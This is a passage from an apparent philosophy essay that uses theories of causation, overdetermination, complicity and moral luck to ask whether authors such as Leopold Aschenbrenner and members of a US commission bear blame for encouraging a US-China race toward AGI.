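Wright can answer that he means "sufficient" in the stricter sense of causally sufficient, which requires every stage of the process by which a stone breaks a window to have taken place, including the stone's hitting the glass. Ben's throw fails because his stone never hit the glass. This answer works, but it makes the test much less informative, because we have to know which process was completed before we can apply the test, and that is most of what we wanted to find out. In the commissioner's case,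 the critic still has to ask what she read and when.

Gunnemyr thinks the test fails in other cases, even if Wright can deal with Ben. In one, an engineer flips a switch that sends a late train down the right-hand track rather than the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as late as it would have anyway. The flip was a necessary part of a sufficient set that also included the approaching train and the right-hand track, so the test counts it as a cause of the late arrival, even though the engineer did nothing to make the train late. Similarly, suppose the publicity around an essay led the commission's staff to send an existing proposal to one commissioner rather than another, and either would have put it forward in the same words on the same day. The essay would pass the NESS test as a cause of the recommendation without having done anything to promote it.

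The test also counts too many omissions as causes. If Bob promises to water Joan's plant and forgets, his failure is a cause of its death. But the Queen of England didn't water it either, and her omission also passes the test. By the same reasoning, every senator who didn't speak against the commission's proposal helped to cause whatever followed from it. Gunnemyr adopts a solution close to one by the philosopher John Mackie, which is to consider only the possibilities that are relevant in the context. The Queen watering the plant isn't one of them, because nobody expected her to.

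He concludes that the NESS test identifies acts that were involved in an outcome's history, whether or not they contributed to it. Involvement matters for blame, since nobody is to blame for an outcome her act had no part in. But it doesn't explain what reason someone had not to act. If the essay only changed the route a proposal took, its place in the history gives critics very little reason to object.

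### Helping while the outcome is open

Nefsky tries to say which contributions do matter. *The Problem of Collective Impact* gives the example of people who vote for Hillary Clinton because they want her to win. Most of them don't think their own vote will decide the election. They think of it as a small but real step towards her winning, and Nefsky, who calls this helping, thinks they are right.

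Some causal contributions don't help, however. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo describes a driver who finds a parking meter already paid up to six o'clock, when parking becomes free, and adds another coin. The police later see time on the meter and don't write a ticket. The coin is part of the reason they see that much time, but it was useless, because the driver wouldn't have gotten a ticket for an unpaid meter anyway.

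Under Nefsky's 2017 definition, an act that could be part of the cause of an outcome could help to bring it about if, at the time of the act, the outcome might fail to occur at least partly because too few people act that way. The outcome must therefore be possible but not yet certain. A person then has a reason to do her part if the outcome is good and a reason not to if it is bad. Critics of race rhetoric face a demanding requirement, because they have to show that the outcome they object to might have failed to occur because too few people argued for it.

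Nefsky thinks the resulting duties are what Kant called imperfect, meaning that they leave people some choice about when to act on them. Someone who should limit her driving because of climate change must drive less overall, but no particular drive need be wrong. A columnist who calls for victory over China every week would then be easier to fault than someone who does it once. This gives Aschenbrenner some protection from blame, though less than it gives most people, since a long and widely read essay is a much bigger contribution than one drive.

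### Whether the race was still open in June 2024

Nefsky calls a case open if the outcome is undecided and depends on what people do, and closed if the outcome is already settled. An open case may still include harm that nobody can prevent. Climate change will do serious damage whatever happens, she says, but a huge amount depends on future emissions. Likewise, some rivalry over AI was certain by June 2024, but its severity was not yet certain.

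Neither Washington nor, as far as the public record shows, Beijing had begun a state AGI programme, and talks on safety had just started in Geneva. Whether either government would start a programme, and how the talks would go, depended partly on what officials believed about AGI and about each other. The number and quality of people arguing for a race could therefore affect both.

The commercial race was different, and it was probably the largest part of the AI race. OpenAI, Google and their competitors were building larger models to win customers and investors, and they would have kept doing so even if essayists in Washington had written nothing. The pace of that work was still uncertain, but a lack of essays about China was unlikely to slow it. On Nefsky's account, Aschenbrenner's essay therefore did very little to help it along.

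Defenders can't use later events to show that the rest was already settled, because Nefsky's conditions apply at the time of the act and concern the possibilities that a person deciding what to do should take seriously. Aschenbrenner himself thought the length of the American lead was still undecided, and he wrote to make it longer. If he was right that a long lead is the safest course, he was helping to bring about a good outcome that was still possible, and Nefsky's account supports him.

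It isn't always obvious, though, which acts count as acting "in that way". Gunnemyr imagines adding a pint of sand to the cart carrying water to Parfit's thirsty men. If the relevant kind of act is pouring a pint into the cart, the sand seems to help. Nefsky responds by describing the act more specifically, as pouring in water. But specific descriptions can mislead too. Driving a fossil-fuelled steam car contributes to climate change, yet so few people own one that the climate will never depend on how many of them drive.

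The essay is just as hard to classify. The category "writing about AI and China" also includes articles that plead for a treaty, while "book-length essays by people OpenAI has fired" covers too few works for any policy to depend on them. A critic wants to classify the essay as "writing that pushes Washington to race", but she can do so only if she already knows which writing does that. The chapter on guarding the laboratories may have had no effect on the race, or may even have slowed Chinese progress by making secrets harder to steal.

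### Machines, slippery floors and a demon

Fanciullo doubts that helping without making a difference has any point. He changes the water cart story so that there are no other donors. A single machine will release either 9,999 pints or nothing, and you must decide whether to add yours. If the machine works, nobody will notice your pint, and if it doesn't, your pint alone won't relieve anyone's thirst. Fanciullo suspects that most people will see no reason to add it. Yet the men may go thirsty for lack of water in the cart, as in the original story, so Nefsky's account seems to imply that you should add your pint.

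She could reply that a machine doesn't act, so too few acts of pouring can't be why the men go thirsty. Fanciullo then replaces the single machine with 9,999 machines, each as likely to add a pint as one of the original donors was. Your pint has the same effect as before. It would be odd if you had a good reason to pour when the other donors were people but not when they were machines, and odder still if the lives of everyone else on earth depended on the water, as in another of his cases.

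An essayist's contribution to the race looks pointless if policy depends on whether a few large companies lobby on it, but more useful if policy depends on many people who make up their minds separately. Companies said much less about a state AGI programme than about chips and regulation, so that proposal probably depended more on individuals.

Fanciullo also imagines neighbours who don't care about the thirsty men but are standing on a slippery floor, so they may fall and spill their water into the cart by accident. He thinks you have less reason to add your pint here than when the others mean to help, and he suggests that the reason to contribute depends on other people's intentions. This is somewhat plausible for good causes, where people want to join a common effort, but much less so for harms. If several people are about to let poison run into a well, your reason not to add more doesn't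 depend on whether they mean to kill anyone. A critic who objects only to what the essay contributed therefore doesn't need to show that the people calling for a race were acting together.

Chappell raised a different objection in *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015). He was responding to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that voters earn moral credit for contributing to a good party's victory even when it wins by far more votes than it needs. Chappell imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless at least fifty people vote against it, and who will torture one puppy for each person who does. If you know that fifty votes are already in, you obviously shouldn't add another. Chappell thinks this would still be true if, instead of a puppy being tortured, you only lost a lollipop by voting. Saving the world is about as important as an outcome can be, so if a lollipop outweighs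 an unnecessary contribution to it, unnecessary contributions are worth practically nothing.

If he is right, passing the NESS test gives an author almost no reason to stay silent. A fifty-first vote can pass the test if the demon counts all the votes together, but it is still worthless. If Washington had already heard more than enough calls to race, any good the essay did by warning the laboratories about spies would easily outweigh its unnecessary contribution to the race.

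Nefsky can agree with Chappell about the demon, because once fifty votes are in the box the world can't end for lack of votes. In a similar example from her 2023 paper, two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another puts in ten, which together buy three bars. A third has only a quarter, and Nefsky says that adding it would be useless, even though it would go into the machine with the rest of the money. She argues that critics who want her to find a reason against contributing to an inevitable harm have confused two problems. Her account is meant to explain how people can avoid harm that is still avoidable. Why someone should take no part in a harm that will happen anyway is a separate question, which she illustrates with Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who could take a job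 in weapons research that somebody else will otherwise take.

This is a good answer to Chappell's example, but it doesn't answer his broader challenge. Without the X-ray vision, the voter no longer knows whether fifty votes are in, and her vote may save the world. She then has a strong reason to cast it, but its expected effect already explains that reason, and it isn't clear what helping adds. Nefsky's account explains something that expected effects don't only where a contribution has no real chance of making a difference and the outcome is still open. Fanciullo's example of the machines is a challenge to exactly those cases, and Nefsky's reply on open and closed cases doesn't answer it.

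### Making a race harder to call off

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, give a precise account of how a redundant act, like Tom's load, can make an outcome harder to prevent. They start with two engineers who notice a fault in a nuclear reactor and each press a button that shuts it down safely. Either button would have been enough, so neither engineer made a difference to whether the reactor shut down. But because both pressed, a disaster would have required two people to act differently instead of one, so each engineer made the safe shutdown more secure.

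An outcome's security is its distance from the nearest relevant possibility in which things go the other way. This distance can be measured by the number of people who would have to act differently. The idea of security also applies to harms. You and two other people paint your boats with toxic paint, and the lake you share can survive only one toxic boat. Two of you would have to change paint to save it. If you had used safe paint, the lake would still have died, but only one other person would have had to change. You had a reason to use the safe paint because it would have made the lake's death less secure.

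Suppose that a race policy lasts as long as at least 51 of 100 senators support it, and that 70 do. Ending it would require 20 of them to change their minds. An essay that wins over one more senator raises that number to 21. The policy would have lasted just as long and cost the same without the essay, but anyone who wants to end it now has one more person to persuade. This is probably the best account of how "Situational Awareness" affected the general consensus on China, where it had little chance of changing the outcome. It works less well if the essay only made existing hawks more certain. They may be harder to persuade, but the number who would have to change their minds is the same, so a critic would need another way to measure how far the policy is from ending.

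Gunnemyr and Touborg also think that Nefsky pays too little attention to what other people actually do. They imagine a game show in which you and Sally stand on opposite sides of a wall and win a million dollars each if you both raise your hands or both keep them down. Sally raises hers. On Nefsky's account, you still have a reason to keep yours down, because that could have helped if Sally had done the same, but it would in fact have lost you both the money. Aschenbrenner's plan was similar in that it could work only if officials both built a long lead and spent part of it on safety. If they take up the call to race and ignore the rest, the essay may make things worse, even though the plan could have worked with their cooperation. The commission's specific proposals left out safety, which counts against the essay. But Aschenbrenner couldn't know in June 2024 what others would do, and this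 affects how much blame he deserves.

The hardest case for their account is a consensus too firm to strengthen. If all 100 senators already support the race policy, an essay can't win over another, and fifty would have to change their minds for the policy to lose its majority, with or without the essay. The essay doesn't make the policy any more secure, so their account gives no reason not to write it. Washington was never that united, even about China, and there was far less agreement about AGI.

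A consensus can also be firm because its members will never leave. Suppose the 70 senators have staked their careers on the race and none of them will ever change sides. Gunnemyr and Touborg treat every choice open to the people involved as a relevant possibility, however unlikely they are to make it. The senators could change their minds, so winning over a seventy-first still makes the policy more secure. A defender will object that this security is worthless because nobody will test it. In effect she holds the senators' choices fixed, so the policy can't fail and the reason disappears. Gunnemyr and Touborg think people's intuitions waver here because they switch between these two ways of looking at the case. They say something similar about Fanciullo's machines, where your reason to add water depends on whether we count it as a real possibility that each machine might have done otherwise.

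Their approach seems right for the boat owners, any of whom could easily have bought a different tin of paint. It is less convincing for senators who have campaigned against China for a decade. Even where it gives someone a reason, it leaves open how strong that reason is. Suppose everyone votes at the same moment in the demon's referendum, and you know fifty others will vote to save the world. Your vote would make the world more secure, because one more person would have to vote differently to doom it, but hardly anyone would let a puppy suffer for that added security. If the consensus on China was as reliable as those fifty votes, Aschenbrenner had some reason not to strengthen it, but an honest belief that the country needed his warning would easily have outweighed that reason.

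## When every author can give the same excuse

If the consensus on China was too firm for one essay to affect, that was because so many people had kept it up in speeches, commission reports, company submissions and other essays. Each author could point to the rest and say that their own contribution made no difference. If the no-difference argument excuses Aschenbrenner, it seems to excuse the others too, and then nobody would be to blame for a race that many people worked to bring about.

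Suppose thirty authors call for a dangerous policy, and the government adopts it if at least twenty do. Each can truthfully say that the other twenty-nine were enough. Under premise 1, which limits blame for an outcome to people whose acts made a difference to it, none of the thirty is to blame for the policy. Yet the government would not have adopted it if any eleven had stayed silent. Critics can fairly say that an argument with this result proves too much.

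In the actual debate, some people may have been necessary. The 2021 commission led by Eric Schmidt may have been needed for part of the rise in the Pentagon's AI budget, and the 2022 chip controls may have depended on a few officials. Under Premise 1, critics could blame those people. But their guilt would then depend on luck, since a few more hawkish reports in 2021 could have cleared Schmidt's commission without anyone on it acting better. An author who feared blame could even protect herself by persuading colleagues to publish similar arguments.

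### Harms without culprits

A defender can accept all this and still say that some disasters have no culprits. In a bank run, each customer who hears that others are withdrawing their money sensibly withdraws hers, and together they ruin a sound bank. In his 1988 draft, Parfit pictured people on a map where higher ground stands for better outcomes. When a harm is overdetermined, they are in a flat valley and can reach higher ground only by moving together. The group has done worse than it could have, although each member did the best she could given what the others did. He added that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each of them is blameless, nobody is to blame for the harm.

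This is right about the bank, but the customers are innocent because the money was theirs and they stood to lose it, not because their withdrawals were redundant. A customer whose withdrawal broke the bank would be just as innocent. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, describes a case in which nobody has such a reason. Ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man called Chen. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have killed him. A defender of premise 1 can blame every thrower for trying to hurt Chen, but must say that none is to blame for his death. Katz thinks each of them wrongfully helped to cause it, and most people will agree.

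Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, showed how people could exploit the excuse. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns up his victim's machine a thousand times, in steps too small to feel. They then reorganize so that each presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one step, and the victims suffer exactly as before. If nobody is to blame for a difference that no victim can feel, the torturers escape blame just by reorganizing. Someone who believes, as Parfit did, that pain can get worse by unnoticeable amounts can still blame each torturer for the pain he adds. Premise 1 offers no similar way to blame people who arrange for more participants than the harm requires.

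So whether the thirty authors are innocent depends more on their reasons than on their number. If they all concluded after careful thought that the country would be in danger without the policy, the outcome may well be nobody's fault, and that is not a paradox. It is harder to excuse a company that invoked China to avoid safety tests, however many other companies did the same. Parfit also noted that a person in a flat valley loses nothing by stepping towards the better outcome, so she ought to do it if there is the slightest chance that enough others will. An author with no serious warning to give is in much the same position, except that she would lose her fee by not writing the essay.

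### Which acts belong to the set

To deal with overdetermined harms, Parfit argued in his book that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Two gunmen whose bullets hit at the same moment act wrongly because together they kill their victim. If the thirty authors together harm people, each of them acts wrongly, and pointing to the other twenty-nine is no excuse.

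To apply the principle, we have to know who is in the group. The victim would have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the killers. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Among the thirty authors there is no single smallest group, because any eleven could have stopped the policy, and there are more than 54 million ways to choose eleven from thirty. Parfit saw this problem in a case where five rescuers stand on a platform that needs the weight of only four.

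We could repair the rule by counting everyone who belongs to at least one of the smallest groups. That would include all thirty authors and leave out Astaire. It would also leave out an author whose essay no official noticed, so critics would still have to show that "Situational Awareness" influenced somebody.

Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, doubts that any such rule is enough. An author can say that her essay changed nothing and was therefore no part of what did the harm. Critics can't answer her just by showing that the rule counts her as a member of the group. They have to explain why membership makes her act wrong. Parfit came to a similar view. He wrote in 1988 that in many cases we can define the group only by picking out the people whose acts have real effects, and then we might as well judge each act by its own effects. He still thought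 it useful to remember what we do together, because harms spread thinly over many people are otherwise hard to take seriously.

Latecomers cause another difficulty. Parfit concluded that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that does good if she believes it is already large enough, as when the cart carrying water to the thirsty men is full before she arrives with her pint. If the same were true of groups that do harm, an author who believed that Washington had heard enough calls to race would have no moral reason to hold back her own, and the no-difference excuse would return. But a gunman who knew that someone else was about to fire would also have no moral reason to hold his fire, which is the kind of verdict Parfit introduced the principle to avoid. A critic who relies on the principle has to treat harming differently from helping and explain why.

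### Whether the set harms anyone

Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, denies that the set does any harm in such cases. He imagines submitting a paper to a journal that rejects it if either of two reviewers advises against it, and both do. Neither reviewer made him worse off, because the other's advice was enough. By Parfit's rule, the two of them together harmed him. But each would have advised against the paper whatever the other did, so if they had not both done so, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected it. The pair of reviews therefore didn't make him worse off either. Petersson keeps the view that harming someone means making him worse off, so he concludes that the pair didn't harm him.

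He suspects that the word "together" misleads us by suggesting accomplices, neither of whom would have acted without the other. Other philosophers disagree. *Plural harm* lists several who think that an account of harm as making someone worse off works only if it allows several events to harm a person jointly.

For the thirty authors, the answer depends on which alternative we consider. If they had not all called for the policy, twenty-nine of them probably still would have, and nothing would have changed. Critics imagine a Washington in which none of them did. Petersson can reply that this possibility is much more remote. It is less remote if authors write because others have written, since removing a few early texts might then remove many later ones. But in that case the early authors made a difference in the ordinary way, so we can blame them without a principle about sets.

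Petersson thinks that harming someone requires making a difference, but he rejects premise 1 because he thinks responsibility does not. He argues that people can share responsibility for an outcome if their acts were causally involved in it, even if none of those acts made a difference. He had already argued in his 2004 paper that an act belongs in the set because of its own causal relation to the harm, so on his view an author isn't guilty merely because she belongs to a crowd. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's principle, but ties the wrongness of such acts to what the people intended.

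### Joining in

Complicity is the responsibility a person bears for a wrong by joining in it with others or knowingly contributing to it. One theory of complicity centers on intentions. Eight thousand men flew in the thousand planes that firebombed Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 999 planes would have killed exactly as many people, so each crewman could say he had made no difference. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) holds every crewman accountable because each intentionally took part in the bombing, which makes it something he did along with the others. Lawson (2011) applies the same principle in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* to genocide, whose wrongness seems to be more than the sum of the individual murders.

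As Katz explains the theory, people act jointly if their ideas of a shared goal overlap enough and each voluntarily does something meant to contribute to it. They don't have to like the goal. A crewman who opposes the bombing but flies because he fears a dishonourable discharge has still joined in.

Katz argues that shoppers don't meet even these modest conditions. Carla buys a dress from a large chain whose suppliers use child slaves. The chain's employees work together to sell goods at a profit, but Carla only wants a dress. She isn't acting jointly with the other customers either, since she probably never thinks about them.

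Essayists are harder to place, but independent ones are at most a very loose group. Unlike Carla, people who write race rhetoric share a goal of sorts, because they want the United States to beat China and write to help it do so. Aschenbrenner even named his position "AGI Realism", as one might name a movement. But two strangers who write to the council about the same dangerous junction also share a goal, and it would be odd to say that they are acting together. The writers also disagree about what winning means. Aschenbrenner wanted America to reach superintelligence first, with time to spare for safety, while David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology. By contrast, Andreessen Horowitz and whoever built its website against California's safety bill were a group in the full sense.

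Nefsky points out that an act that can't affect the result may not count as taking part. Suppose a torturer turns the dial up one notch for fifty dollars, and only because she has realized the victim won't feel it. She may not be trying to torture anyone. An author who published only for money, convinced that nobody in power would notice, could say something similar. Aschenbrenner can't say this, because he wrote to be heeded.

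A member of a group may be accountable for what another member did without having done anything wrong. In Kutz's example, which Nefsky discusses, you spread our picnic blanket over a bed of flowers while I fetch the drinks from the car. I may owe the gardener an apology, because it was my picnic too, but I wasn't at fault. When sapphire wrote "we contributed to this" on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers may have felt accountable in this way for what Aschenbrenner did, without having done anything careless.

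Many harms, including most pollution from cars, come from people who aren't acting together. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that individuals still have duties to organize in response to such harms. An author who worries about race rhetoric might therefore do more by getting colleagues to agree on better habits, such as checking claims about what China is building, than by being the only one to stay silent.

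### Knowingly helping

On Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's account, as Katz reports it, people can be complicit without sharing a joint project. A person is responsible for complicity if she voluntarily contributed to someone else's wrongdoing and knew, or should have known, that it was wrongdoing and that her act would contribute to it. She then has a moral case to answer, though good enough reasons may still justify what she did. Her act doesn't have to make a difference, as long as it could have been necessary on some realistic path to the outcome. For instance, most of the rocks thrown at Chen might have missed, and any given thrower might have been one of only ten who hit him.

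This definition suits a lone essayist better than Kutz's does, but he can be an accomplice only if somebody else does wrong, and a critic has to say who did. Suppose it was officials who rushed towards AGI without enough care over safety. The critic then has to argue that Aschenbrenner should have foreseen in June 2024 that they would do this and that his essay would help them. He had warned against rushing and believed that a long American lead would prevent it. If that belief was reasonable, he isn't responsible for complicity in their haste, even if it turned out to be wrong. If he should have known that officials would act on his call to race and ignore the rest of the essay, he has to answer the charge of complicity.

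If the essay influenced nobody, there was no complicity. Katz considers an extremist whose posts even his fellow extremists ignore, and calls what he does closer to attempted complicity. Katz also grants that one purchase among millions contributes very little, and doubts that complicity makes such purchases wrong, all things considered. That concession helps someone who wrote a forgotten op-ed more than it helps Aschenbrenner, because his contribution, if he made one, was much larger than a single purchase.

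### Twelve votes for one report

In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), Vuko Andrić distinguishes structured groups such as companies and universities, which have their own decision-making procedures, from unstructured ones such as the passengers on a bus. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a structured group, unlike essayists writing separately. It has a chair and takes votes, and all twelve members voted for the 2024 report that called for an AGI programme.

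If seven votes were enough to adopt the report, any one commissioner could have voted against it without changing the result, since blocking it would have taken six changed votes. So each of the twelve can give the same excuse people give for Aschenbrenner, but it sounds much worse coming from them. They knew about each other, they had a common task, and each voted in order to complete it. They produced the report together, in the same sense that the crews bombed Dresden together. Every member has to answer for its main recommendation if it was a mistake, and can take some credit if it was wise.

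The excuse also fails for a more ordinary reason. The report would still have passed if any one commissioner had voted against it, but not unanimously, and Congress and readers in Beijing would have seen that the commissioners disagreed. If unanimity gave the recommendation more weight, then each commissioner's vote made a difference. One essayist's silence, by contrast, would not have shown anyone that opinion in Washington was divided.

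A commissioner might say that she voted for the report because of its other recommendations. Katz discusses a similar case, in which an agency gives a government money for the arts while knowing that it is carrying out ethnic cleansing. Katz thinks the agency is complicit, perhaps because the gift makes the whole government look more legitimate. A vote for a report likewise lends authority to everything in it. Still, a commissioner who argued against the AGI programme and then voted for the report has a better defence than Michael Kuiken, who proposed the programme.

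Blomberg and Petersson argue, in the collection edited by Campbell and Torpman, that a group can fail to meet a duty without every member being at fault, and that a member who identifies strongly with the group can still be right to feel guilty. That could be true of a commissioner who did everything she could to improve the recommendation.

### Early voices and late ones

Early authors seem more to blame than late ones, since they couldn't point to others already making the same claim. When Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", they may never have heard such a claim before. But Parfit noticed that coming first doesn't make a contribution any less redundant. Once someone has added a surplus pint to the water cart, the men would have had just as much to drink if any one donor had given nothing. The donors differ in what they had reason to believe,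 because the early ones had no reason to expect a surplus and the latecomer could see that the cart was full.

When the outcome is harmful, what later authors knew also counts against them. In 2017 it was hard to foresee what American officials and companies would do with talk of a race. By 2024 they had used it to justify bigger military budgets and to fight safety rules. A later author therefore had more reason to think her essay would be redundant, but she could also see more clearly what she was joining. Unless she could be nearly certain that her essay would change nothing, what she could see seems to matter more, because people who can see a harm coming have less excuse for adding to it.

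An author can be late to one argument and early to another. Aschenbrenner was late to describe China as a rival in AI, but he was one of the first to argue for a government AGI project to a wide audience. He can use a latecomer's excuse for the general alarm about China, but not for the AGI project.

### Who started it

Defenders of American authors often point to an earlier Chinese document, the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. Its drafters could likewise point to earlier American documents. In October 2016 the Obama White House published a national strategic plan for AI research and a report on how the government should prepare for AI. The American planners noted that the United States no longer led the world in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Nine months later, the Chinese drafters wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI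 as a strategy for improving their competitiveness and security. But Chinese government agencies had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, five months before the American documents, so the Americans could give the same excuse.

None of these plans called for a race to AGI. The White House's advisers thought general AI was at least decades away, and they made ethics and safety two of the seven priorities in their research plan.

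"They started it" is also a different excuse from "it would have happened anyway". The thirty authors are redundant because the policy needed fewer of them, but a race between two countries needs both. If either had stayed out, there would have been no race, so under premise 1 neither government could excuse itself by pointing to the other.

An earlier Chinese plan might instead justify what the Americans did. Parfit describes a poisoned man who is about to die painfully. A bystander saves someone else's life in the only way he can, which also kills the poisoned man instantly and painlessly. Parfit blames only the poisoner, because the bystander saved a life and left the dying man no worse off. Americans who raced only because China was already racing, and who protected people by doing so, could compare themselves to the bystander.

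But the comparison requires a Chinese race to AGI for them to respond to, and China's 2017 plan was to build an AI industry, not to race to AGI. It gave Americans a good reason to fund research and compete for customers, but little reason to start a crash programme to build AGI. The White House's 2016 plan would likewise have given China little reason to start one.

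## Blame for writing and blame for the race

An author who points to an earlier Chinese plan, or to thirty colleagues who wrote the same thing, is denying blame for the race, but she hasn't yet addressed whether she was at fault in publishing. To conclude that she isn't to blame at all, her defenders need premise 4, that an author is to blame for publishing an essay only if she is to blame for the race it encouraged. Few people would accept the same principle about guns or cars.

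### Shots that miss

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes a man who fires at his enemy at the same moment as a sniper. The enemy dies, and the autopsy shows that only the sniper's bullet hit him. The man isn't responsible for the death, but he is responsible for trying to kill. The same goes for carelessness. Two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in front of him. The other hits nobody but is still to blame for neglecting his car.

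People who use the no-difference argument can admit this. In Gunnemyr and Touborg's *You Just Didn't Care Enough* (2023), Ann is one of three boat owners whose toxic paint kills the lake they share. "I accept that I may be blameworthy for using the hazardous paint," she says. She denies only that she is to blame for the lake's collapse, because her neighbours didn't care either and their paint was enough to cause it.

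Without premise 4, a critic can blame an author whose essay changed nothing, but must still show what the author did wrong. The gunman was at fault because he meant to kill, and the driver because he neglected his brakes. Most people who write about China mean to do good, so publishing an essay that nobody heeds is not in itself like firing and missing. The critic needs something more specific, such as a claim about Chinese laboratories that the author knew to be false, or a danger the author noticed and left out.

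### The same essay in two different years

We often blame people more when things turn out badly. A man who shoots someone dead seems more to blame than one who misses because his target trips, although neither controlled whether the target tripped. Yet it seems that we should judge people only for what they can control. Philosophers call this conflict the problem of moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when we rightly judge someone for something that depends in large part on factors beyond her control.

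Suppose Edith and Conrad write word-for-word identical essays, with the same motives and the same evidence about what everyone else is writing. Edith's comes out when nobody else with any influence is making the same case, and her government joins a dangerous race because of her essay. Conrad's comes out when, unknown to him, twenty other texts are already enough to persuade his government to join.

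If luck can't change how much blame people deserve, Edith and Conrad deserve the same amount. Michael Zimmerman defends this view by distinguishing the scope of a person's responsibility (what she is responsible for) from its degree. In his example, which Gunnemyr discusses, George shoots Henry dead, while Georg fires at Henrik in the same circumstances and hits a passing bird. George is responsible for more than Georg, but he is no more blameworthy. Likewise, Edith would be to blame for an essay and a race, and Conrad only for an essay, but Conrad would deserve just as much blame, even if he could prove that his essay changed nothing. On this view, if the essay was honest and careful, neither of them deserves any blame, whatever happened afterwards.

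If luck does matter, Edith deserves more blame than Conrad. Gunnemyr argues that Henry's mother could fittingly resent George for the rest of her life, but that it would be excessive for Henrik's mother, whose son is alive, to resent Georg for that long. If people are blameworthy to the extent that others' resentment of them is warranted, then George is more blameworthy than Georg. On this view Conrad still deserves some blame, since Henrik's mother also has every right to be angry.

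Talbert (2024) argues in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* that outcomes never add to blame. We resent people for showing too little regard for others, he says, and a bad outcome is not itself a lack of regard. To support this, he compares two pairs of assassins. The first pair shoots a victim whom either bullet would have killed, and the second shoots a hardier victim who dies only because both bullets hit. The philosopher Sara Bernstein suggests that people are more responsible for a death the more they contributed to it. But the first pair contributed more if causing is a transfer of energy, while the second pair did if causing is making a difference. Talbert finds it implausible that we need to settle the theory of causation before we can say how blameworthy the assassins are.

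He is probably right about the assassins. We could also decide whether Conrad had been more careless than Edith without knowing which commissioner read what, and when. It's less clear that the argument covers George and Georg. Someone could hold that it matters a great deal whether a person's act helped to kill anyone, but very little how much it contributed.

Experiments by Kneer and Machery give us a reason to distrust our reactions to outcomes. People who compared two versions of a story that differed only in how it ended mostly blamed the characters equally. When each participant read only one version, those who read the more harmful one blamed the character more, almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent. Aschenbrenner's readers will only ever see one version of events, and many will judge his essay reckless if relations with China end in disaster and prudent if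 they go well. David Enoch compares such choices to a basketball coach's choice of who takes the last shot of a tied game, which is fairly judged by the odds she had, whether or not the ball goes in.

### When the outcome was unavoidable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) links the common excuse "It was unavoidable" to the principle that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, gave the best-known argument against the principle. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Black's plan made the act unavoidable without helping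 to cause it, and Jones seems fully responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

A common reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom", is that Jones still has a thin alternative, because it is up to him whether he shows the sign Black is watching for. Aschenbrenner had a much more substantial alternative. Nobody would have made him write if he had hesitated, and he could have left the China chapter unpublished. Torpman (2024), in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, argues that one condition for blaming someone for a choice is that she could have chosen differently. Aschenbrenner meets that condition because he was free not to publish, even if the race itself was unavoidable.

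Frankfurt's case helps critics less with blame for the race itself. Black never intervenes, so Jones's own decision explains what he does, but the other hawks in Washington did act. Unavoidability also seems to excuse people for some outcomes. Sartorio discusses a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to help. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. She thinks he is responsible for not trying, but not for the death.

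### Two people who don't press a button

Nobody is to blame for the sharks, but Sartorio also considers a case where the obstacle is another person who is behaving just as badly. A chemical plant will explode unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same moment. Both know what to do but can't talk to each other, and both keep reading magazines. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone. In a second version, a machine is supposed to press one of the buttons, but that button jams.

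She thinks the worker in the second version is lucky, like the man on the beach, and is to blame only for not trying. But in the first version each worker is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise each worker's negligence would excuse the other, even though their negligence together led to the disaster.

More surprisingly, she claims that neither worker caused the explosion. She argues that failing to press one button isn't a cause when the other has jammed. Otherwise, we would have to say that a doctor caused a death by not removing a tumour that no surgeon could have removed. Whether a person or a machine was in charge of the other button shouldn't matter to causation, so the workers' separate failures don't cause the explosion in the first version either. Their joint failure to press both buttons at once causes it, and each of them is responsible for that. She compares this to not clapping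 at the end of a concert. Your neighbour thinks you rude, but clapping takes two hands, so it would be odd to say that your left hand alone caused that reaction.

Gunnemyr rejects the argument. He thinks it can matter whether a person or a broken machine controls the second button, because the person could have pressed it and the machine could not. If so, the first worker's failure may be a cause of the explosion in the version with the person but not in the version with the machine, and he is responsible for an explosion that he did help to cause. The dispute changes very little for an author, since both philosophers think the second worker's failure doesn't excuse the first.

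If two columnists each print a reckless claim about China, and either claim alone would have sunk a round of talks, they are in much the same position as the two workers. But Sartorio's reasoning depends on the other person also being at fault. If the release of DeepSeek's R1 model would have led to the haste of 2025 anyway, Aschenbrenner is closer to the worker with the jammed button. He may also be closer to that worker if the other people who called for a race were careful and sincere. A critic who uses this argument against him therefore has to show that a good part of Washington behaved badly too.

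### Not caring enough

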